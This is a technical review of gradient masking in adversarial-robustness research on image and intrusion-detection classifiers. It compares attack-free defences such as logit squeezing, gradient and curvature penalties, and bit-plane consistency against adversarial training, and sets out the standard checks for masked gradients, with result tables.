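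They then repeated the attack using the difference between the two logits as the loss. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under APGD, as a percentage of 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly. One network trained only on clear marks, and the other also trained on artificial borderline marks.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
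|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks | Logit difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Clear and borderline | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Clear and borderline | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the entire image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed. With cross-entropy, the network trained on clear marks scores 100% even at this budget. The network also trained on borderline marks seems to become more robust as the budget increases, though it isn't robust at any budget in the table.

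The network trained on clear marks may be robust to small changes, since the better attack failed at 8/255. The cross-entropy attack gave the same 100% score at that budget, but it would have done so whether or not the network was robust.

### Loss surfaces with many peaks

If large logits cause masking, penalising them might prevent it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed several penalties on logits, two of which don't require adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits on any image. The paper reported that clean logit pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

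Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested both penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Kannan and colleagues had not released these models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the training images as in the original method. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD with a budget of 0.3. The small steps are 0.01 and the large ones about 0.2.

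| Training | No attack | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Logit squeezing appeared to have 70.6% robust accuracy under the first attack, which used the default settings of the time. Better settings and many restarts cut that to 5.0%, while the adversarially trained network lost only about seven percentage points.

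On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, changing the attack settings reversed the ranking. Logit squeezing scored higher than adversarial training under default PGD (27.0% versus 16.0%) but lower under the strongest attack (1.7% versus 6.7%).

These networks have nonzero gradients. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the network's prediction. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops there. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high enough peak.

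This explains why restarts helped so much. If one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single attempt will almost always fail, but the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000.

An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients can still get stuck on the same low peaks if it searches by climbing. Mosbach and colleagues tried one such attack, SPSA, which estimates a direction from the scores of randomly chosen nearby images. Against SPSA with one start, the logit-squeezing network kept 54.1% accuracy on digits, more than it kept under well-tuned PGD.

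Penalties like these can change the loss around an image in unintended ways. Logit squeezing only penalizes large logits, and a network can keep its logits small just as well with a bumpy loss surface as with a smooth one.

### Noise in the training updates

The way a network updates its weights can also affect its gradients. One example is differentially private training, which limits how much a trained network can reveal about any single training image. At each update, it clips the gradient from each image to a maximum length C, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times C. These gradients adjust the weights, and neither the clipping nor the noise involves adversarial examples.

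Tursynbek and colleagues found that some settings of C and σ seemed to improve robustness as well as privacy, but they used only gradient-based attacks. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the test on handwritten digits with two small networks and more kinds of attack.

On two private networks of the same design, trained with C at 10 and σ at 2 or 3, PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. Boenisch and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary. The two networks that had resisted PGD were among the easiest to fool with this attack. Within an L2 distance of 1, it succeeded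 on 98.3% and 93.6% of images, compared with 19.1% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

Boenisch and colleagues also looked for the settings that mask gradients most strongly. With σ at 2 and C at 5, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 95.3% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, however, made the private network look slightly more robust than the ordinary one, because it needed a perturbation of 1.34 on the private network and 1.20 on the ordinary one. Most of the gradients inside the private network were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

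The second network design showed little sign of masking, since PGD reached 100% success at every privacy setting. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 91.5% of images at the noisiest setting, compared with 27.5% under ordinary training. Private training made both designs easier to fool at high noise levels, but PGD failed to detect this in one of them, so the training method alone was not enough to predict which design would show masking.

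#### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, which also makes the training updates noisy. Zou and colleagues used it to train image classifiers, with a guess at the class as the action. Half the time, the network draws its guess from its own probabilities π. The rest of the time, it guesses uniformly at random. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Training minimises

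−E[ log π(a | x) · 1(a = y) ]

where a is the guess, E is the average over guesses, and 1(a = y) equals 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

Only correct guesses contribute to this loss, and each contributes −log π(y | x), the ordinary cross-entropy. The method therefore amounts to cross-entropy training on a random selection of images, in which images the network already tends to classify correctly are more likely to be selected. With ten classes, the chance of a correct guess ranges from 5% to 55%. The objective does not involve altered images, so there is no obvious reason for it to produce robustness.

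A six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with reinforcement learning had 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same design with ordinary supervised training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about two points lower than the supervised network's, at 88.5%. Reinforcement learning took 2,000 passes through the data, while supervised training took 100.

The advantage nearly disappeared under other attacks. The table gives accuracy for the two networks.

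| Attack | Budget | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L2, 7.0 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | "7.0", norm not stated | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| APGD, targeted | as above | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Square Attack | as above | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| PGD examples transferred from the supervised network | L2, 7.0 | – | 8.3 |

The transfer result is the strongest evidence because it uses the same budget as the 56% result. PGD examples made on the supervised network reduced the other network's accuracy to 8.3%, so the other network's true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 8.3%.

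An L2 budget of 7.0 is also 14 times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it allows a change of about 32/255 to each one. A working attack with that budget should defeat almost any network.

The results for other networks suggest that Zou and colleagues' L2 attack generally worked poorly. An ordinary ResNet-18 with supervised training kept 46% accuracy under it. A pretrained version kept 68%, compared with 65% for its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning. A failed attack is a more likely explanation than the one Zou and colleagues give, which is that deeper networks learn smoother functions and so have some natural robustness. Gomes found that a ResNet-18 trained on clean images scored 0% under PGD, and undefended networks generally fall to 0% at much smaller budgets than this.

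Zou and colleagues report that L∞ PGD at 16/255 left the reinforcement-learning network with 4.2% accuracy, while L2 PGD at 3.5 left it with 65.5%. The L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget allows, because changing each colour value by at most 16/255 gives a total L2 size of at most 16/255 × √3072, or about 3.48. Assuming both tests used the same trained network, adversarial examples within the L2 budget therefore existed for at least 95% of the images, and the L2 attack missed most of them.

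At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the reinforcement learning network also did better under PGD, by 71.2% to 53.9%. Zou and colleagues report no other attack at that budget, so we don't know how much of that gap is real. An L∞ limit of 2/255 allows changes of similar overall size, and the supervised network did slightly better at that limit, by 73.0% to 71.9%.

The AutoAttack figures are hard to interpret because an appendix gives their budget as 7.0 without naming the norm. If the norm were L2, the supervised network should have scored no higher under APGD than under PGD, but it scored 15.4% under APGD and 5.0% under PGD. For all four networks that Zou and colleagues tested, the APGD scores are within about two points of the L∞ PGD scores at 8/255, so the real budget was probably an L∞ limit of about that size. The fall from 56% to 16.7% does not compare two attacks of equal strength. The comparison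 between networks is still fair, and the gap between them was below 1.5 points under every component of AutoAttack.

Results on a harder dataset with 100 classes followed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning scored 13.1% under L2 PGD, compared with 2.5% for supervised training, but under cross-entropy APGD it scored 4.2%, below supervised training's 4.8%.

Zou and colleagues also investigated why PGD failed by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps of the attack. It stayed around 0.8 for the supervised network but fell to about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network, so each step partly undid the one before. The reinforcement-learning network's gradients were also smaller during the attack, with a length of about 0.1 compared with 0.6. Before the attack, the average lengths were much closer, at 1.95 and 2.16.

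How far the attack moves depends heavily on the direction of its steps. It took 250 steps of length 0.3. If they all pointed the same way, they would reach the limit of 7.0 after 24 steps. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the expected distance after all 250 would be about 0.3 × √250, or 4.7. With successive steps partly cancelling, it would be shorter still. The gradients' small size should matter less, because L2 PGD rescales each gradient to a fixed length before each step.

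Zou and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines, which bounds how far PGD can raise the loss, given the lengths of the gradients along its path, and how far it can reduce the network's margin, given the distance it travels. Both bounds concern only the path PGD takes, so they would hold even if an adversarial example lay a short distance away in another direction. The theorem therefore explains why the attack fails without implying that the network is robust.

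Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. They still regard masking as a practical benefit because many attackers rely on PGD. That benefit is small if an attacker can train an ordinary network on the same data and transfer adversarial examples from it, as Zou and colleagues did.

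### Small networks for detecting intrusions

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) makes an even stronger claim for attack-free training. It compares about 2,200 configurations of classifiers that label network traffic as harmless or malicious, varying the number of layers, the number of input features, the activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) and the use of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

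Their preferred design has one hidden layer, about 30 input features and the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input. Attacks at the largest budget succeeded less than 30% of the time against this design with no defence. Deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features and adversarial training failed more than half the time. This comparison changes the depth, the features and the training method at once, so it can't show that leaving out adversarial training helped.

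Some of the advantage could be real. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, in a linear model, the combined effect of many small changes grows with the number of inputs. Cutting 123 features to 30 would reduce the effect an attacker could have by about three-quarters if the weights stayed the same size.

The advantage of ReLU is more doubtful. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, it comes from gradient masking, because ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs, which blocks the attack's gradient. If that is right, the success rate is lower because the attack is weaker, not because the network is more robust. But the explanation may be wrong, since most of the image classifiers that PGD defeats easily also use ReLU.

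The study's tests can't establish whether the ReLU networks masked their gradients. It used FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD, all of which follow the gradient. The two iterative attacks generally did better than FGSM, and attack success rose with the perturbation budget, which is mildly reassuring. But elShehaby and Matrawy ran no gradient-free or transfer attacks. They could have tested the ReLU networks on adversarial examples made for their smooth-activation networks, which the attacks fooled far more often.

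## Penalising input gradients: when a small gradient means real robustness

Some defences deliberately shrink the input gradient by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of ∇ₓL at each clean image. Networks trained this way have held up well under AutoAttack. But a small gradient can also hide a network's weakness, because PGD and similar attacks use that gradient to choose their steps. A saturated softmax, for example, makes the gradient tiny but leaves the network as fragile as before. Whether a small gradient reflects robustness depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes.

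### How far a perturbation can raise the loss

The penalised training objective is

minimise over θ: average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖∗ ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions square the norm. The star marks the dual norm, which gives the most that a perturbation of size 1 can raise a linear function. Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly linear, so

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x) ≤ L(x) + ε ‖∇ₓL(x)‖∗

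Under an L∞ budget, the FGSM step is the perturbation that raises a linear function most. It raises the function by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its absolute entries), so the L1 norm is the dual of the L∞ norm. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the L2 norm is its own dual. When λ equals ε, the penalised loss is a first-order estimate of the worst loss within the budget. Adversarial training estimates the same worst loss with an attack.

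Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 and an L2 gradient norm of 1, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5. The estimated worst loss is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The model classifies an image correctly whenever the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. By this estimate, no attack within the budget can make the model misclassify the image.

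The estimate ignores curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If the curvature is at most ν in every direction throughout an L2 budget, then

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂ + ½νε²

If ν is 20, the last term is 2.5 and the bound is 3.1, which is too high to guarantee robustness. The gradient norm could grow from 1 at the image to 11 at the edge of the budget. The curvature ν would have to stay below about 0.75 to keep the bound below ln 2.

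Shrinking the gradient further would barely help. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove a theorem about a two-class problem in which the loss near the image is exactly quadratic. Let c be the gap between ln 2 and the loss at the image, g the gradient, ν the largest curvature and u the direction of that curvature. The length r of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer then satisfies

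(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

In the example, c is 0.59. With no curvature, the attacker would need a perturbation of 0.59, which is over budget. With ν at 20 and the gradient pointing along u, both bounds are 0.20. If a penalty then reduced the gradient to zero but left the curvature unchanged, r would rise only to √(2c/ν), or 0.24. The image would still be easy to attack, but PGD starting from it would not move because the gradient there would be zero.

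On a few images, even undefended networks have small gradients that stop a gradient-based attack without making the network robust. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran ten-step PGD on a standard ResNet-50 using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack failed on 0.25% of them, where the average L1 gradient norm was 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

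Measuring curvature only at the image itself can also mislead. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero almost everywhere, and their slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet. A useful measurement has to compare the loss or its gradient at points some distance apart.

### Early gradient penalties

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the squared L2 norm of the input gradient in small networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST). They used double backpropagation, which computes the gradient with respect to the image and then how that gradient depends on the weights. This method slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

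Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with defensive distillation and with adversarial training on FGSM examples, and plotted each network's accuracy as the budget grew. Penalised networks resisted FGSM examples generated on other networks, especially at large budgets. They were more vulnerable to examples generated on themselves, which also fooled all the other networks. This is the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues saw in their masked network, and it suggests that the gradients were informative but that robustness to direct attacks was limited. Ross and Doshi-Velez gave no accuracies for multi-step attacks, and they chose λ partly by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples.

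They left out those accuracies because multi-step attacks on the penalised networks often produced images that resembled the target class. In a pilot study with 11 people, participants judged 46% of the attacked SVHN images from the penalised network to look most like the target digit, against 40% from an ordinary network and 2% from a distilled one. On MNIST, the figures were 16%, 2% and 0%. The sample was small, but if an attack has to make an image look like the target digit, the gradient it follows probably carries real information about the classes.

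Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, made the penalty cheaper by estimating the gradient norm from two values of the loss:

‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here h is a small step and d is the gradient scaled to length 1, or the scaled sign of the gradient for L∞ attacks. If "50% faster" refers to speed, this method took about a third less time on CIFAR-10 than double backpropagation would have. Training an ImageNet network this way took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

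Because the step has a finite length, the penalty also discourages some curvature. But with h at 0.01, the step for L∞ attacks changes each CIFAR-10 colour value by only about 0.0002, far less than 8/255. The measured effect still extended beyond the step. Finlay and Oberman estimated the largest error of the linear approximation within an L2 distance of 0.5. The error was 1.80 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for both a network with a strong L2 penalty and an adversarially trained one.

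They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Boundary Attack and LogBarrier, which searches beyond the image's immediate neighbourhood. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The table gives accuracies, converted from their CIFAR-10 error rates under L∞ attacks.

| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
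| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%, but it is under two points for perturbations of 2/255 and almost 13 points at 8/255. On ImageNet, their strongest penalty raised top-five accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%. With the same penalty, accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.1%.

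Their main evidence against masking is that PGD found the smallest perturbation on most images. One of the other attacks found a smaller one on what they call a significant portion of images, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness by some amount. They did not report results for each attack separately.

Finlay and Oberman's second piece of evidence is a theoretical bound, but it is not a certificate because it depends on an estimate of the linear approximation's error. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ at 1, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the attacks raised the error rate to 58.7%. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images. They also obtained a true certificate for a version of an L2-penalised network that averages its outputs over noisy copies of the image. This certificate covered 37% of images at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 8% for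 an undefended network.

### Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that a few rounds of adversarial training greatly reduced a network's curvature. To find out whether this caused the robustness or merely accompanied it, they reduced the curvature by another route. Their method, CURE, adds this penalty to the loss:

γ ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where γ sets the strength and z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The penalty is small when the gradient stays the same over a step of length h. It doesn't require the gradient to be small.

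CURE is attack-free only in a loose sense, because x + hz lies in the direction of an FGSM step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set h to 1.5 and give pixel values as 0 to 255. On that scale, the step would change each colour value by only 0.03 of a level. If h applies to images scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by nearly 7/255, almost the full attack budget. The 0 to 1 scale fits better with their aim of measuring curvature across the neighbourhood an attack can reach. CURE would then compute gradients at what are in effect FGSM examples, but it would not train the network to classify them correctly.

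The researchers applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the large standard classifier WideResNet-28-10 kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. A ResNet-18 kept 36.3%, compared with 43.7%. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates a direction from nearby scores.

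Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on both networks. Accuracy fell from 41.4% to 38.5% on the larger network and from 36.3% to 33.7% on the smaller one, about the same as the three-point drop for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Square Attack was weaker than all three gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 47.7% and 43.5%. CURE therefore shows no more sign of masking than standard adversarial training does, and its success supports the view that low curvature helps cause robustness.

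CURE measures curvature in one direction at each training image, so it can miss curvature elsewhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a bound on the curvature of the whole network from the properties of its layers and proposes penalising that bound instead.

### Consistency across bit planes

A network can also learn to ignore small changes without an explicit gradient penalty. In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020) trained networks to give similar logits for an image and a coarse copy of it. A bit plane is the set of binary digits at one position in every colour value. The high planes hold the image's broad structure and the low planes its fine detail.

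For CIFAR-10, the method adds random noise of up to eight levels to each colour value, rounds the result down to a multiple of 32 and adds 16. A value of 100 becomes 112 three times out of four and 80 otherwise. If q(x) is the coarse copy and z(x) the vector of logits, the training loss for each image is

L(θ, x, y) + λ ‖z(x) − z(q(x))‖₂²

The rounding takes place only during training, so the finished network has no step with a zero derivative.

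A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 34.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255. PGD-based adversarial training reached 47.0% with nearly the same clean accuracy, but took 3.7 times as long. Most of the benefit did not depend on bit planes. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the coarse copy with a copy containing uniform random noise of up to 8/255, the network still reached 31.9%. Both versions penalise how much the logits change over a short distance, so they work roughly like a gradient penalty in random directions.

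Replacing the squared L2 norm in the penalty with the L1 norm produced masking. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.1% on unaltered images and from 35.7% to 46.8% under 20-step PGD. But on 1,000 test images, 100 random restarts of 500-step PGD cut the L1 version's accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%. The L2 version lost less than a percentage point over 1,000 restarts of a 50-step attack. Neither version was trained on adversarial examples, so training without them can't explain why only the L1 version had masked gradients.

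The other checks on the L2 version are less informative. It kept 70.5% accuracy under SPSA, and an adversarially trained network kept 70.8%. Both figures are far above the PGD results, so SPSA was too weak here to reveal much. Attacks that included the consistency penalty in their loss did no better than ordinary PGD. Addepalli and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. They used an iterative version of FGSM to decide when to stop training, so an attack influenced which network they kept.

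### Smooth activations

Most early work on gradient penalties used ReLU networks and fell well short of adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the activation function. They penalised the L1 gradient norm at clean images in a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activations. The table gives ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack.

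| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network and used nearly the same training recipe, so the comparison is unusually close.

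To isolate the effect of the activation function, they trained ResNet-50s with three different ones. With ReLU, the gradient penalty gave 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 16.9% on unaltered images. With GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, the penalty gave 30.0% and 60.3%. With SiLU, another smooth function, it gave 30.6% and 61.8%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with all three, giving 31.6–33.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

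The ReLU network failed to learn the task rather than masking its gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to minimise because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the joins between its linear pieces. ReLU may still work with some forms of the penalty, since Finlay and Oberman obtained their CIFAR-10 results with ReLU networks and finite differences.

In the Swin Transformer, the penalty reduced curvature as well as the gradient. The average largest curvature fell from about a million to 0.79, almost the same as the 0.75 under adversarial training. The penalised and adversarially trained networks also had the same average gradient norm at clean images. But along the path from each image towards an adversarial example, the curvature and the loss grew faster in the penalised network. This may explain why adversarial training led by only 0.4 points at 1/255 but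 by 4.5 points at 4/255.

Several tests suggest that the 51.6% result is not due to masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks changed it by 0.02 points. Accuracy was 63.6% on PGD examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under direct PGD. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

In a related experiment, the same group trained networks so that the gradient of a class's logit would match the edges in the image. A Swin Transformer trained this way kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they matched only the absolute size of the gradient to the edges, the network met the objective with gradients that rapidly switched sign across the image, a degenerate solution that gave no robustness.

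### How the penalties compare with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, networks trained with attack-free penalties score a few points lower than similar networks trained adversarially. All the scores below are for a budget of 8/255, though the PGD attacks had different settings.

| Training | Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 36.3 | 33.7 |
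| Curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| Gradient penalty (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 77.7 | 46.7 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 42.1 |

The network trained with a gradient penalty scored 7.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the matching adversarially trained network scored 6.8 points lower. If the penalty had made the network resistant to PGD in particular, its score should have dropped much more. The penalised network was also eight points more accurate on unaltered images, so some users might prefer it.

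Speed is a weaker argument for the penalties than it once was. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a version of single-step adversarial training reached 42.4% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, about four points above CURE on the same architecture. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.8%, about three points lower than CURE's. Two other forms of single-step training were less robust than CURE. FGSM with a random start scored 35.8%, and plain FGSM collapsed to 0%.

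The strongest robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) score up to 64% under AutoAttack, far above any model trained with a penalty in the table. Differences in networks and training data may explain part of the gap. Other work from 2026 does little to narrow it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* tests its penalty on handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.3. With fixed penalty settings, robustness improved but ordinary accuracy fell by one to two points.

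Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) report in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that robustness peaks when the activation function's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. This range may not apply to gradient penalties, because they trained all their networks adversarially and analysed the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the image. By their formula, SiLU has a maximum second derivative of only 0.5, yet it gave the best result among the ResNet-50s trained with a gradient penalty.

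## Standard checks for masked gradients and what they miss

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supported their AutoAttack score with three standard checks for masked gradients: they doubled the attack's steps, transferred adversarial examples from another network and raised the budget. Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that suggest masking, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist for evaluating defences. An evaluator can run the checks on any finished network, however it was trained.

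Athalye and colleagues warned that their five behaviours may not cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues called their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a defence could satisfy every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy every item.

### What each check compares

Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other. An attacker who has the gradients can ignore them, so the best white-box attack can't be worse than the best black-box one. If the attack that should be weaker finds more adversarial examples, the other attack has missed some.

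The table sets out the main checks. A "sound" network here means one whose gradients are informative.

| What should happen | Why | Warning sign | How a masked network can pass | How a sound network can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat single-step ones | PGD can change direction after each step | FGSM succeeds more often than PGD | Masking hurts FGSM more than PGD | PGD's steps are too small or too few |
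| Direct attacks beat transfer attacks | The direct attacker has more information | Transferred examples succeed more often | The other network is too different for its examples to transfer | PGD is badly tuned |
| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones | Gradients show which way to go | Square Attack or a similar method finds examples that PGD missed | The gradient-free attack is weak or has too few queries | PGD gets stuck on a few images in a small test |
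| Accuracy falls as the budget grows and reaches zero at a very large one | A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does | Accuracy levels off or rises | A large budget lets PGD get past the masked region | PGD has too few steps to cover the distance |
| Extra steps and restarts stop lowering accuracy | A finished search gains nothing from more time | Accuracy keeps falling | The gradient is zero, so extra steps do nothing | Long searches still find a few more examples |
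| Random sampling finds nothing new | A guided search should beat a blind one | Random points fool the network where PGD failed | Adversarial examples are too rare to hit by chance | PGD is badly tuned |

Several of the false alarms come from PGD's settings. For instance, ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel value by at most 5/255, while FGSM moves it by the full 8/255. PGD could then do worse than FGSM even on a network with unmasked gradients. The result is still useful because it shows that the evaluator needs a better attack.

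The budget check is useful because we know the correct result in advance. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. The ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues attacked with cross-entropy failed this check, with 100% accuracy at a budget that let the attack turn an image into any other. Accuracy can also rise with the budget. The network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255 correctly classified 71% of unaltered images, but 88.5% after an FGSM attack with the same budget.

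Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the attack improves. They say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published attack needed a million. The logit-squeezing network that Mosbach and colleagues tested failed a similar check, since extra restarts cut its accuracy from 39% to 5%. A network with a gradient of exactly zero would pass the step-doubling check, because PGD does no better after 10,000 steps than after ten.

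Random sampling is the least sensitive of these checks. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, uniform random noise shifts the output with a standard deviation 1/96 the size of the shift from FGSM. If an attacker needs half of FGSM's shift to change the answer, a random point would have to be 48 standard deviations from the average, which no feasible number of samples would produce. Putting a rounding step in front of this model would stop PGD, and random sampling would still produce no adversarial examples.

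Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image as well as on average. Two attacks that each succeed on 60 of 100 images look equally strong on average, but they could both succeed on as few as 20 of the same images, in which case each missed 40 adversarial examples that the other found.

### Why passing proves little

A failed check is direct evidence that the attack missed adversarial examples or did not finish searching, but a pass can mean either that the main attack is good or that the attack used for comparison is bad. Athalye and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry between attacking and defending, since one successful attack is enough to break a defence but the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

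Gomes ran several of the checks on a range of CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the percentage of images that four of these networks classified correctly. The first network is the clean-trained one with capped updates described earlier. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training. SPSA is the only purely gradient-free attack in the table.

| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
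|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, capped updates | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples, 16/255 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

The first network passes every comparison in the table. PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA, does better with a larger budget, and reduces accuracy to 0% when the budget is unlimited. But AutoAttack shows that the network has no robustness at 8/255. Gomes identified it as masked with an additional check that flags a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as suspicious.

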